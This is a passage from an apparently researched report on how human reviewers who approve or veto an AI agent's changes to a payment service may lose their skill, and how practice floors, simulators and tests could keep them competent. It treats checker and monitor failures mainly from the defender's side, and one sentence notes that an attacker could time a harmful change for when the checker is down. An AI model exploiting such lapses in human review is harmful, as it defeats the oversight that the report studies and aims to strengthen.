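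The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it. Pilots whose minds wander may make mistakes because they are distracted during the test, even if they have forgotten nothing. Pilots who navigate well may also find it easier to follow what the computer is doing, so their skill could explain their attention. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues called for research on whether active monitoring preserves skill, but doubted whether people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

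Tatel cites several studies suggesting that people retain a skill better if they rehearse it in their heads, which gives some support to the optimistic view. An engineer who reads a proposed change and works out what it would do to a failed transfer before looking at the agent's explanation rehearses much of the original task, while one who reads the explanation first and finds it plausible rehearses very little. This is the difference between active and passive processing that Endsley and Kiris described.

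Reviewing also gives engineers less of the feedback that Bainbridge thinks working knowledge depends on. An engineer who writes a faulty change usually finds out when it breaks something. A reviewer who refuses a harmless change may never learn that it was harmless, because it never runs. If the reviewer approves a harmful one, the damage may appear weeks later in a merchant's complaint that somebody else handles. Reviewing could therefore keep engineers familiar with how changes look while their understanding of what changes do gets worse.

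Researchers could directly test whether reviewing preserves skill by randomly assigning experienced engineers to write changes, review an agent's changes, or do neither for six months. They would measure everyone's unaided skill before and after. If reviewing preserves skill, the reviewers should decline less than the engineers who did neither. Comparing the reviewers with the engineers who kept writing changes would show how much skill reviewing fails to preserve. Researchers should measure writing and judging separately, since an engineer could lose the ability to write changes but keep the ability to judge them.

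### Whether a good judge must be able to do the work

If judging and doing are separate abilities, losing one may not matter much. A coach can spot a flaw in a gymnast's routine without being able to perform it. Tatel similarly notes, when defining procedural skill, that someone may recognise the right movement without being able to produce it. An operator who needs engineers only to veto bad changes to the payment service might then accept that they can no longer write its code, provided they can still tell a bad change from a good one.

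The pilots' responses to the instrument faults partly support this. They noticed that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, though they often failed to check or diagnose it. Noticing may be enough to refuse an approval request, because an engineer who thinks a change looks odd can block it and ask a colleague, whereas a pilot has to keep flying. But the faulty instruments' readings differed visibly from others in the cockpit, and a harmful change may contain no such contradiction. An engineer who can tell that a change looks odd but can't explain why will also refuse many harmless changes, and so may soon face pressure to stop refusing.

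Evidence from medicine suggests that better practitioners are better judges of advice. Sánchez reports that in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and to 45.5% among the most experienced. But years of experience are an imperfect guide to skill. In Norway, the less experienced doctors reported polyps more often than the experienced ones in every phase, either because they looked more carefully or overestimated the polyps' size.

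A trial by Goh and colleagues shows how hard it can be to recognise a better answer than one's own. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases to diagnose. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model, had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access could have scored much higher by adopting the model's reasoning where it was better, but on average they did not. They may have prompted the model poorly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

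Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily a person can check the machine's output. When an AI system draws a box around a possible polyp, the doctor can look at that spot and decide whether it is one. When the system proposes a diagnosis for a complicated patient, checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis unaided. This is still a hypothesis, but it explains why people can judge some kinds of work they couldn't do themselves, but not others. It also fits Lin and colleagues' argument that an overseer must be able to rebuild the reasoning behind an output.

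The payment service's requests probably differ in the same way. To refuse the deletion of a customer database, an engineer needs to know that customers still use it and that no backup exists, but doesn't need to know how to build a database. But judging a change to the rules for retrying transfers requires tracing what the service would do with a payment that the bank accepted but never confirmed. That tracing is most of the work of writing the change, so an engineer who has forgotten how to do it can't judge the change well.

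## Whether new reviewers can learn the work they must judge

An engineer who joined the payment service after the agent took over may never have traced what happens to a payment that the bank accepted but never confirmed. Older colleagues learned to do this as juniors, by retrying failed transfers, changing minor settings and finding out the next morning what they had broken. The agent now does that work, so the new engineer may never gain a skill that the older engineers risk losing.

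This problem develops slowly. If a tenth of the service's engineers leave each year and newcomers replace them, then after seven years fewer than half of the team will have made such changes by hand. Until then, experienced colleagues can catch many of the mistakes that newcomers miss, so the operator may not notice the gap until few people are left who could teach the work.

### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

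In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a small experiment on how AI affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code (a library) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant in a chat window that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

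According to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the experiment, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

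The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people learn from getting stuck. The median participant without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the median participant with AI ran into one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI help also makes people less persistent, which would give them even less of this practice. Debugging is also the part of the quiz closest to a reviewer's job, since a reviewer has to see when a proposed change is wrong.

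Quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six groups:

| Use of the AI assistant | Participants | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then left the writing to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
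| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The last row describes only two people, but it is the most interesting for human review, because a conscientious reviewer also starts from machine-written code and questions it until they understand it.

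More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so the experiment shows how competent programmers learn a new tool, which is a much smaller step than becoming an engineer. It also lasted only about an hour, and a programmer who needed Trio for a job might study it properly later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because working with an agent requires even less participation from the user.

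### School students with two kinds of AI tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chat program based on GPT-4 that gave answers on request. A third set had a tutor based on the same model, with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer.

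The table adds the estimated effect of each program to the average score of the classes without AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Unrestricted chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor that gives hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with the unrestricted chat did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in the exam than students without AI. (The 17% is relative to the other students' score, whereas Shen and Tamkin's gap is 17 percentage points.) The hint-giving tutor largely removed the harm, with an estimated effect on the exam close to zero (the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2). But students who more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor still learned no more than students with a textbook.

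When Bastani and colleagues sent the unrestricted chat the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it solved the problem correctly only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had caused the harm, students should have lost most on exam questions that resembled the problems it got wrong. There was no clear sign of this for reasoning errors, which were most of its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse mainly because they had used the chat as a crutch. The tutor's instructions also contained the correct solutions and common student mistakes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints.

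Students misjudged what they had learned. Those with the unrestricted chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. So an operator shouldn't rely on new engineers to report that they aren't ready to hold a veto.

### Surgical trainees and robots

These experiments measured learning within a single session. Beane, who studies how people learn at work, spent two years observing surgical training, which robots had already changed. Surgeons traditionally learn by taking part in operations. An open operation usually needs several hands, so a resident (a doctor training in a speciality) begins with small steps and gradually takes on more. A surgical robot lets one surgeon at a console control the camera and several instruments, so the surgeon needs the resident much less.

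Beane watched 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 others, according to his IEEE Spectrum article *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). His paper *Shadow Learning* (2018) reports that the usual way of learning worked well in open surgery but not in robotic surgery, where residents had little to do. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice". According to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, some had only five or ten minutes alone at the controls during a procedure. The article also reports that Beane thought at most one in five residents at top institutions was succeeding, an estimate based on observation and interviews rather than a test of surgical skill.

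The minority who succeeded did so in one of three ways. Some specialised in robotics early, to the detriment of the rest of their training. Some spent every spare minute on simulators and videos of operations. Others ended up operating with little supervision on procedures at the edge of their ability. Beane calls these practices shadow learning because they went against the profession's norms. The third practice would be a poor model for the payment service, because letting a junior engineer make difficult changes to live payments unsupervised would recreate the risk that led the operator to reserve those changes.

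The surgical trainees lost practice even though the robot made no decisions, because experts needed less of their help. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM), Beane describes a similar effect of AI. It speeds up senior engineers but can undermine younger workers who learn by collaborating with them. A senior engineer who can give a small repair to an agent has less reason to give it to a junior and then explain what went wrong.

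Developers' reports partly support this. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey that compares programming with and without AI, developers reported that with AI they talked through problems with peers less, received less feedback on their code, and stepped through code with a debugger less often. They also more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported little or no difference in how much original code they wrote or how often they found and fixed bugs, so they had not simply become reviewers.

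### Fewer entry-level jobs

Juniors can learn at work only if they are hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, examined payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

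The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to support their own work. If this continues, employers will keep the people who learned before AI but will have fewer successors to choose from.

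It isn't clear how much of the gap AI caused. Part of the gap predates ChatGPT, it shrinks when adjusted for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not causal estimates. The figures also measure access to jobs, not skill. One employer might hire half as many juniors but train each of them better, while another might hire as many as before but have them only approve an agent's work.

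### Whether reviewing alone can teach the work

Perhaps new engineers can learn to judge changes by reviewing them, without the old apprenticeship of writing them. Someone who reviews an agent's work sees many more changes in a year than a junior engineer could write.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some students instructed a coding agent and accepted or rejected its edits. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and added features to it without the agent.

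Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did slightly better when adding features, apparently because they started with better code, but did worse after adjustment for that advantage. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least. Novices who used the agent produced games as accurate as those of more skilled students who used it, but understood them less, so a manager couldn't tell from the finished work who was ready to review it.

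These results show that reviewing code teaches people less about that code than writing it does. They don't show that reviewing teaches nothing, since every student either reviewed or wrote. The students spent less than an hour on the first task and didn't know questions would follow, whereas a trainee reviewer would have months of practice and a reason to pay attention.

Economic models of the problem assume an answer to this question. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate routine work and thereby stop producing the experts who could check the machines. With simplified symbols, their equation is

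change in expertise = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d × S

Here E, W and P are the time spent on education, routine work and practice in simulations, respectively. The fidelity of the simulations, σ, runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). The weight of theory relative to practice, γ, is between 0 and 1. S is the existing stock of expertise, d is the rate at which it fades, and δ sets the overall speed of learning.

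Because the equation multiplies education by practice, no amount of teaching can make up for having no practice. If γ is 0.3, a 90% cut in routine work reduces the flow of new expertise by about 80%. Simulations with a fidelity of 0.5 could restore that flow, but trainees would need two hours of simulation for each hour of lost routine work.

The equation has no term for time spent reviewing, which amounts to assuming that reviewing teaches nothing. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a computer simulation built on the opposite assumption, that reviewing develops people's expertise. Much depends on which assumption is right, but neither model tests this.

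### Simulators and AI tutoring

Simulators have an advantage over ordinary reviewing because the learner sees what a bad decision would have done. A trainee could approve a faulty retry rule and watch a simulated payment service pay its merchants twice. But the simulator would contain only the failures its designers thought to include. Some of Beane's trainees did learn with simulators, but they were unusual people who gave up their spare time for it, so a simulator might help an average trainee less.

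AI can also teach. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool. This group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. About a week later, it was still 5.1 points ahead. Earlier, KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time* reported on an experiment with fewer than 200 students, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class.

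These gains don't necessarily contradict Shen and Tamkin's result. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information about the subject they were tested on. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI took over the programming and error-fixing that the quiz covered. If this difference explains the results, a junior engineer can safely let AI explain how the bank confirms payments, but should still trace an unconfirmed payment without help.

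In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that organisations assign work in a way that trains junior staff. Software would track each junior's skills and assign them tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with help from AI that decreases as they improve. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch AI agents work, which they consider too passive. They have not tested the proposal.

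Such a test would have to run much longer than the existing experiments. Shen and Tamkin, Bastani and colleagues, and Balepur and colleagues all tested people immediately after practice, and Contractor and Reyes waited about a week. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses field data to compare how successive cohorts of learners practise. It finds that newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with using AI, but it can't establish that AI caused the change. An operator could run the randomised trial suggested earlier for experienced engineers with new engineers instead, over a full year, with some of them practising in a simulator.

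## Why better AI weakens the incentive to maintain human skill

Training new engineers and keeping experienced ones in practice cost money every year, but much of the benefit comes only when the AI fails. An operator therefore has less reason to pay for either when its AI fails less often. Three papers from 2026 use mathematical models to study how much skill an organisation should pay for, how much work people must do to keep their skills, and what happens when workers decide for themselves how much to leave to AI. Their numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured how fast reviewers of AI agents learn and forget.

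### When an automated checker improves

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff review changes to software with help from an automated checker that sometimes stops working. At the payment service, this could be a scanner that examines every change the agent proposes. Reviewers' sensitivity (d′) depends on three sources of evidence, which add up once d′ is squared:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

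The baseline, 0.25, measures people's ability to detect without special training. Gan and Gan fix the false-alarm rate at 5%, so the hit rate is the share of the standard bell curve below d′ − 1.64.

Suppose the staff's skill contributes 1 to this sum, and the organisation is considering training that would raise it to 2. The formula gives these hit rates:

| Checker | Hit rate with skill of 1 | Hit rate with skill of 2 | Extra errors caught per 1,000 |
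|---|---|---|---|
| Not working (adds 0) | 29.9% | 44.2% | 143 |
| Weak (adds 2.25) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 94 |
| Strong (adds 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 2 |

The strong checker leaves almost no errors for better-trained people to catch. Training would still be very useful if the checker failed, but in the simulation a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period. Allowing for that chance, training would help people catch about 95 more errors per 1,000 in that period with the weak checker, and about 6 more with the strong one. If training costs the same in both cases, the organisation with the strong checker will buy less of it.

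Gan and Gan's simulation also counts later periods, because skill carries over from one period to the next, with 15% of it fading each time. The table shows the skill each organisation chooses to maintain after its checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Hit rate while it works | Hit rate when it first fails | Hit rate ten periods later |
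|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the staff are barely better than untrained people, who would catch about 13% of errors. The organisation lets this happen even though it counts the full harm of every missed error and foresees that its staff will lose skill. Its hit rate recovers within ten periods because retraining starts at once and takes effect in the next period. With slower training, the recovery would take longer.

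A better checker makes human skill less valuable only if people contribute something while the checker is working. If their skill mattered only during failures, a better checker that failed just as often would not reduce its value. The result also depends on how many false alarms the organisation tolerates. If the tolerated false-alarm rate is below about 2.3%, a better checker can sometimes make human skill more valuable. This happens only while people and the checker together catch less than half of the errors, and with a good checker they already catch more than that.

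### Why the total cost still falls

An organisation that gets a better checker could keep training its staff as before. It would then catch more errors while the checker worked and just as many when it failed. It cuts training only if the saving exceeds the expected harm from the additional misses. Its expected training costs and harm from missed errors, taken together, must therefore be lower than with the old checker.

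In the simulation, organisations that start with equally skilled staff have a cost per period of 1.835 with the weak checker and 0.701 with the strong one, in the model's units. Over the long run, the share of errors missed is 15.0% with the weak checker and 8.8% with the strong one. When the checker fails, however, the share missed is higher with the strong checker, at 41.3% compared with 23.0%. The strong checker still has the better average because the checker is unavailable only a fifth of the time.

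An organisation can lower its own costs without lowering everyone's. Gan and Gan also simulate an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors. With the intermediate checker, its staff's skill is 0.57 instead of 2.46, and they catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. A payment company that leaves merchants to recover duplicate payments would have a similar reason to undertrain its reviewers.

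A regulator or customer could instead require that the organisation can catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. This would not raise costs for organisations using the two weaker checkers, because they already maintain enough skill. It would raise costs by about 15% for an organisation using the strong checker. So the better the checker, the more a fixed minimum standard requires beyond what an organisation would choose to do.

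### How much work people must keep doing

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates two ways AI can improve. It can produce better work when it functions, or it can fail less often. In the paper's model, a firm decides what share of the work should involve a worker who is less skilled than the AI. Involving the worker lowers output today but affects how skilled the worker will be later.

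Let h be the share of work that involves the worker, π the AI's failure rate, s the worker's skill and α the quality of the AI's work when it functions. The rates of learning and forgetting are φ and γ. In each period, the worker gains and loses these amounts of skill:

gain = φ × h × π × (1−π) × (α−s)

loss = γ × (1−h) × (1−π) × (α−s)

Skill stays constant when the two are equal. The factors (1−π) and (α−s) appear in both lines and cancel, which leaves φhπ = γ(1−h), or

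h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Suppose φ is 1 and γ is 0.05. If the AI fails 20% of the time, people must take part in 20% of the work to keep their skill. That share rises to 50% if the AI fails 5% of the time, and to 83% if it fails 1% of the time. At the payment service, 83% is more than 830 of the 1,000 daily actions.

The required share rises because rarer failures give people fewer chances to learn. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) applies the rule to five occupations and describes failures as the only events from which people learn. Singh and colleagues instead assume that a worker needs both a functioning AI to learn from and failures to practise on. They model this with the product π(1−π), so learning is fastest when the AI fails half the time. But because forgetting also happens only while the AI functions, the rule is the same as if people learned from failures alone.

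Even as the required share rises, the share the firm wants to provide falls. The firm involves the worker only as a backup for when the AI fails, so it aims for a level of skill that is just worth its cost. With the values Singh and colleagues use in one of their figures, that level is about 0.25 if the firm expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the next period. On the same scale, the AI currently scores 0.5. If the firm expects 30% instead, the target falls to about 0.08. Workers who do nothing would still be more skilled than that by the next period, so the firm leaves all the work to the AI. The size of this drop depends on invented values, but in this model expecting fewer failures never leads the firm to involve workers more.

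In Singh and colleagues' model, better output from a functioning AI doesn't weaken the incentive to maintain skill, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's model it does, because people help catch errors at all times. Singh and colleagues' model better fits an engineer who takes over only during outages, while Gan and Gan's better fits one who reviews changes every day alongside a scanner.

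Singh and colleagues also consider workers who can change employers. This mobility can reduce training further, because competitors may hire the people a firm has trained. In one example, a firm that builds no skill earns 7.73 per worker, while an identical firm that builds it earns 7.47. But if workers care enough about learning, firms may offer more hands-on work to attract them, and a more capable AI strengthens this motive because there is more to learn from it. However, firms compete mainly for people whose skill is already close to the AI's, so beginners may gain little.

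### When workers choose how much to delegate

Workers often have much of the say over which tasks to delegate to AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who faces many similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest to AI. In the model, the worker builds skill by doing tasks and loses it by delegating them.

In the simple case, the worker always delegates the same share of tasks, p. If Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning, skill settles at

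(1−p)/(1−p+Δp)

on a scale from 0 to 1. If Δ is 2, a worker who delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, one who delegates half ends up with 0.33, and one who delegates 80% ends up with 0.11. Their starting skill makes no difference in the long run.

It does make a difference if workers adjust how much they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi assume that people delegate more when the AI's results are better than their own and less when they are worse. Suppose two engineers and the AI all have a skill of 0.5, and Δ is again 2. One engineer delegates 30% of tasks and the other 40%. The first practises enough to improve slightly, notices that their own work is now better than the AI's, and delegates less, which leads to more practice and further improvement. The second practises too little, falls slightly behind the AI, and therefore delegates more. In the model, the first engineer eventually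 reaches full skill and the second loses all of it. The dividing line for someone exactly as good as the AI is

p = (1−a)/(1−a+Δa)

where a is the AI's skill. Here it is one third.

A better AI lowers the share of tasks an engineer can delegate and still reach full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.8, even an engineer who matches it must delegate less than 11% of tasks, and the limit is no higher for an engineer with a skill of 0.5. The engineer who delegated 30% and kept improving with the weaker AI would therefore lose their skill with the stronger one.

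This engineer would get little warning, because delegating to the better AI improves results at first. The loss appears only later, when someone who had practised without AI would have become better than the AI. The more capable the AI is, the longer it can take to reach that point.

That comparison optimistically assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually does the work perfectly and so beats any imperfect AI. In the trial by Goh and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4 alone diagnosed written cases much better than physicians did. If no amount of practice would let a person match the AI, comparing results would always favour delegation, and the path to full skill would disappear. Delegation would also do no lasting harm to the results, unless the AI failed or somebody had to judge its work.

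### Which assumptions have evidence

All three models assume that unused skill fades. Older research on forgetting supports this, but also shows that the rate varies greatly between tasks. The evidence that using AI erodes skill is weaker, since only one of the two colonoscopy studies found a decline in detection without AI.

Huang and Vishnoi's assumption that people delegate more after good results has some indirect support. Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run with automatic approval about twice as often as new users. But Anthropic's data don't show whether good results caused this difference, or whether users split into one group that delegates more and more and another that delegates less and less. The experienced Norwegian doctors, who seem to have largely ignored their AI, might be on the high-skill path, or they might simply have disliked its sound signal.

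Gan and Gan's assumption that evidence from people and checkers adds up is more doubtful, because it requires the two to make mistakes independently. In the breast-screening study described earlier, the AI had also missed most of the cancers that the second reader missed. When mistakes overlap, people add less to a working checker than the formula implies. This could further reduce the incentive to train people, although training them to catch errors the checker tends to miss would be worth more than the model implies.

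The models' rates of learning and forgetting have the least support. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to estimate these rates for a model much like Huang and Vishnoi's, using data from education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. In each field, they chose the forgetting rate that reproduced a single measured decline. Almost any model with an adjustable rate could do this, and they acknowledge that these fits leave no data to test the model. For aviation, they treat a 38% failure rate on a simulator task as a 38% loss of skill, which assumes that nearly all the pilots could once do it. They also fitted the model to two decades of school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use standing in for delegation, but many other things about schools changed over that period.

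A better test would measure how skill changes after a checking tool is introduced. Gan and Gan suggest giving the tool to teams in random order, recording how much each team still practises, and repeatedly testing everyone with the tool switched off. If the teams' unaided skill stayed steady despite less practice, it would suggest that these models overestimate how quickly people lose skill in that kind of work.

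### If checking correct work also teaches

The rule for how much people must take part changes most if they can learn from output that is correct. An engineer who works through a sound change to the retry rules and sees why it avoids duplicate payments may learn something, even though nothing has failed. Bauer adds this possibility to the rule. If checking correct output teaches a fraction k as much as dealing with a failure, the required share becomes

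h = γ/(φ(k + π(1−k)) + γ)

The table uses the same rates as before, with φ at 1 and γ at 0.05.

| AI failure rate | k = 0 (correct output teaches nothing) | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 (it teaches as much as a failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 26% | 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 83% | 31% | 9% | 5% |

When failures are rare, even a little learning from correct output greatly reduces the share of the work people must take part in. If the AI fails 1% of the time, that share is 31% with k at 0.1, compared with 83% without such learning. The share still rises as the AI improves unless k is 1, but with k at 0.5 the rise is too small to matter much to an operator.

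Bauer thinks k is close to zero and estimates, from rates chosen largely by judgement, that radiologists would need to take part in 92% of cases to keep their skill. At k = 0.5 the estimate falls to 67%. Bauer's evidence for a low k is the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists. It shows that people can judge badly while an AI advises them, but it did not measure what they learned from checking correct suggestions. The experiment with student programmers doesn't give a value for k either. k is probably higher for engineers who work out what a change will do before they read the agent's explanation.

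The rule may also underestimate how much people learn from work they do by hand. Singh and colleagues count hands-on work as involvement, yet in their equation nobody learns from it if the AI never fails. An engineer who writes a change without help gets the same practice whether or not the agent would have made a mistake. If people learn from this practice at the full rate φ, the required share is about 5% at every failure rate in the table. The operator would then need to reserve some ordinary work for practice, but not most of it.

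A lower required share makes skill cheaper to maintain, but in Gan and Gan's model the organisation still buys less training when the checker improves. This happens even though it can buy training directly instead of waiting for failures to give people practice.

### When letting skill lapse is the right choice

Maintaining a skill is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose the payment service has Gan and Gan's strong checker, which fails on five separate days a year. The agent proposes one harmful change a day, and each one that gets through costs $20,000. The operator can maintain skill at the simulation's high level (5.12) or let it fall to the low level (0.48).

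On the 360 ordinary days, the more skilled staff would stop about two more harmful changes. On the five days without the checker, they would stop nearly three more, because they catch 75% of errors instead of 21.5%. Stopping these changes would save about $95,000 a year. If the extra training and practice cost more than that, the operator should let the skill fall, even though its staff will perform badly whenever the checker fails.

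Other safeguards can further weaken the case for maintaining skill. If the operator can pause all changes on those five days, at a cost of $5,000 a day, the high level of skill is worth only about $42,000 a year. Gan and Gan also note that an organisation may need few or no skilled people in reserve if it has a second checker that still works, can safely delay its decisions, or can bring in independent experts in time. Letting skill lapse is therefore easier to justify for routine configuration changes, which can wait a day, than for freezing accounts that criminals are draining.

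Pausing changes when the scanner fails works only if somebody notices the failure. Gan and Gan point out that software can build successfully even when the scanner has not analysed its code, so work can continue unchecked. Their model covers only failures that the organisation recognises. During an unrecognised failure, nobody would pause changes or start retraining, and reviewers would probably go on trusting a scanner that no longer warned them of anything.

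The calculation also assumes that harmful changes are no more common when the checker is down. This may be wrong, because the event that disables the checker can also make harmful changes more common. If a move to a new database disables the scanner and leads the agent to propose ten harmful changes a day instead of one, the high level of skill is worth about $580,000 a year instead of $95,000. An attacker could also wait for the checker to fail before attempting a harmful change.

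If the operator bears only 30% of the losses, upkeep in the original example is worth about $29,000 a year to it, but still $95,000 in total to everyone affected. The operator could then be better off letting skill lapse even though its merchants would be worse off. An operator that has rarely seen its checker fail will also find it hard to estimate how often it will fail. A fixed minimum hit rate avoids the need for that estimate. Gan and Gan show how to calculate the reserve of skill needed to meet it.

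## How to keep a rarely used veto competent

The right way for an operator to maintain its reviewers' skill depends on why a reviewer would miss a harmful action. The table matches remedies to the five ways a veto can fail.

| Why the reviewer misses the action | Remedies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention has worn out | Fewer requests, breaks, shorter shifts | Refusals were rarer after a long run of prompts in Anthropic's trial, which did not test breaks |
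| Errors are rare and the agent is trusted | Planted cases, training with failures, deciding before seeing the AI's advice | Laboratory experiments show some benefit |
| Context is missing | Fuller requests, and time to check them | Fuller prompts more than halved approvals of unsafe requests in one experiment |
| Skill has faded | Practice floors, regular tests, unaided work | Pilots with more recent practice fly better by hand |
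| The engineer never acquired the skill | Supervised hands-on work, simulators | Medical simulators teach some specific skills better than traditional training |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend many of these remedies for people who supervise agents, but do not test them. The most detailed experience comes from nuclear plants and airlines, which have long had to keep people ready for work that machines usually do.

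### Practice floors in nuclear plants and airlines

A practice floor is the minimum recent practice a person needs to keep an authority or licence. eCFR's *Licenses*, part of the online US federal regulations, requires reactor operators at power plants to work in that role for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a qualified operator, including a full tour of the plant and all required shift handover procedures, before working independently again.

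Ordinary shifts provide little practice with emergencies, so the rules also require an operating test every year and a written examination. In the standard training programme, operators practise events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years. They can use a simulator for events they can't safely practise in the plant. Operators who do badly in the evaluations get accelerated retraining. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) planned to revise its operator rules (*The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026), but these requirements still applied in August 2026.

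The minimum requirement for US airline pilots is simpler. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator. A pilot who has not must make three more supervised by a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The check pilot must also certify that the pilot is proficient.

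A floor protects only the skills that people use to meet it. Three landings help a pilot maintain the ability to land, but not the ability to navigate without the flight management computer. The 16 airline pilots tested by Casner and colleagues presumably met this requirement, yet only one navigated without a significant error. A floor for the payment service would have the same weakness if it counted approvals, because an engineer could approve hundreds of changes a quarter without tracing a single payment. A better floor would count changes that the engineer writes by hand or judges without the agent's explanation.

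### Encouraging practice without measuring it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, has relied on encouragement to increase manual flying. After an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) urged but did not require airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, such as when workload was low.

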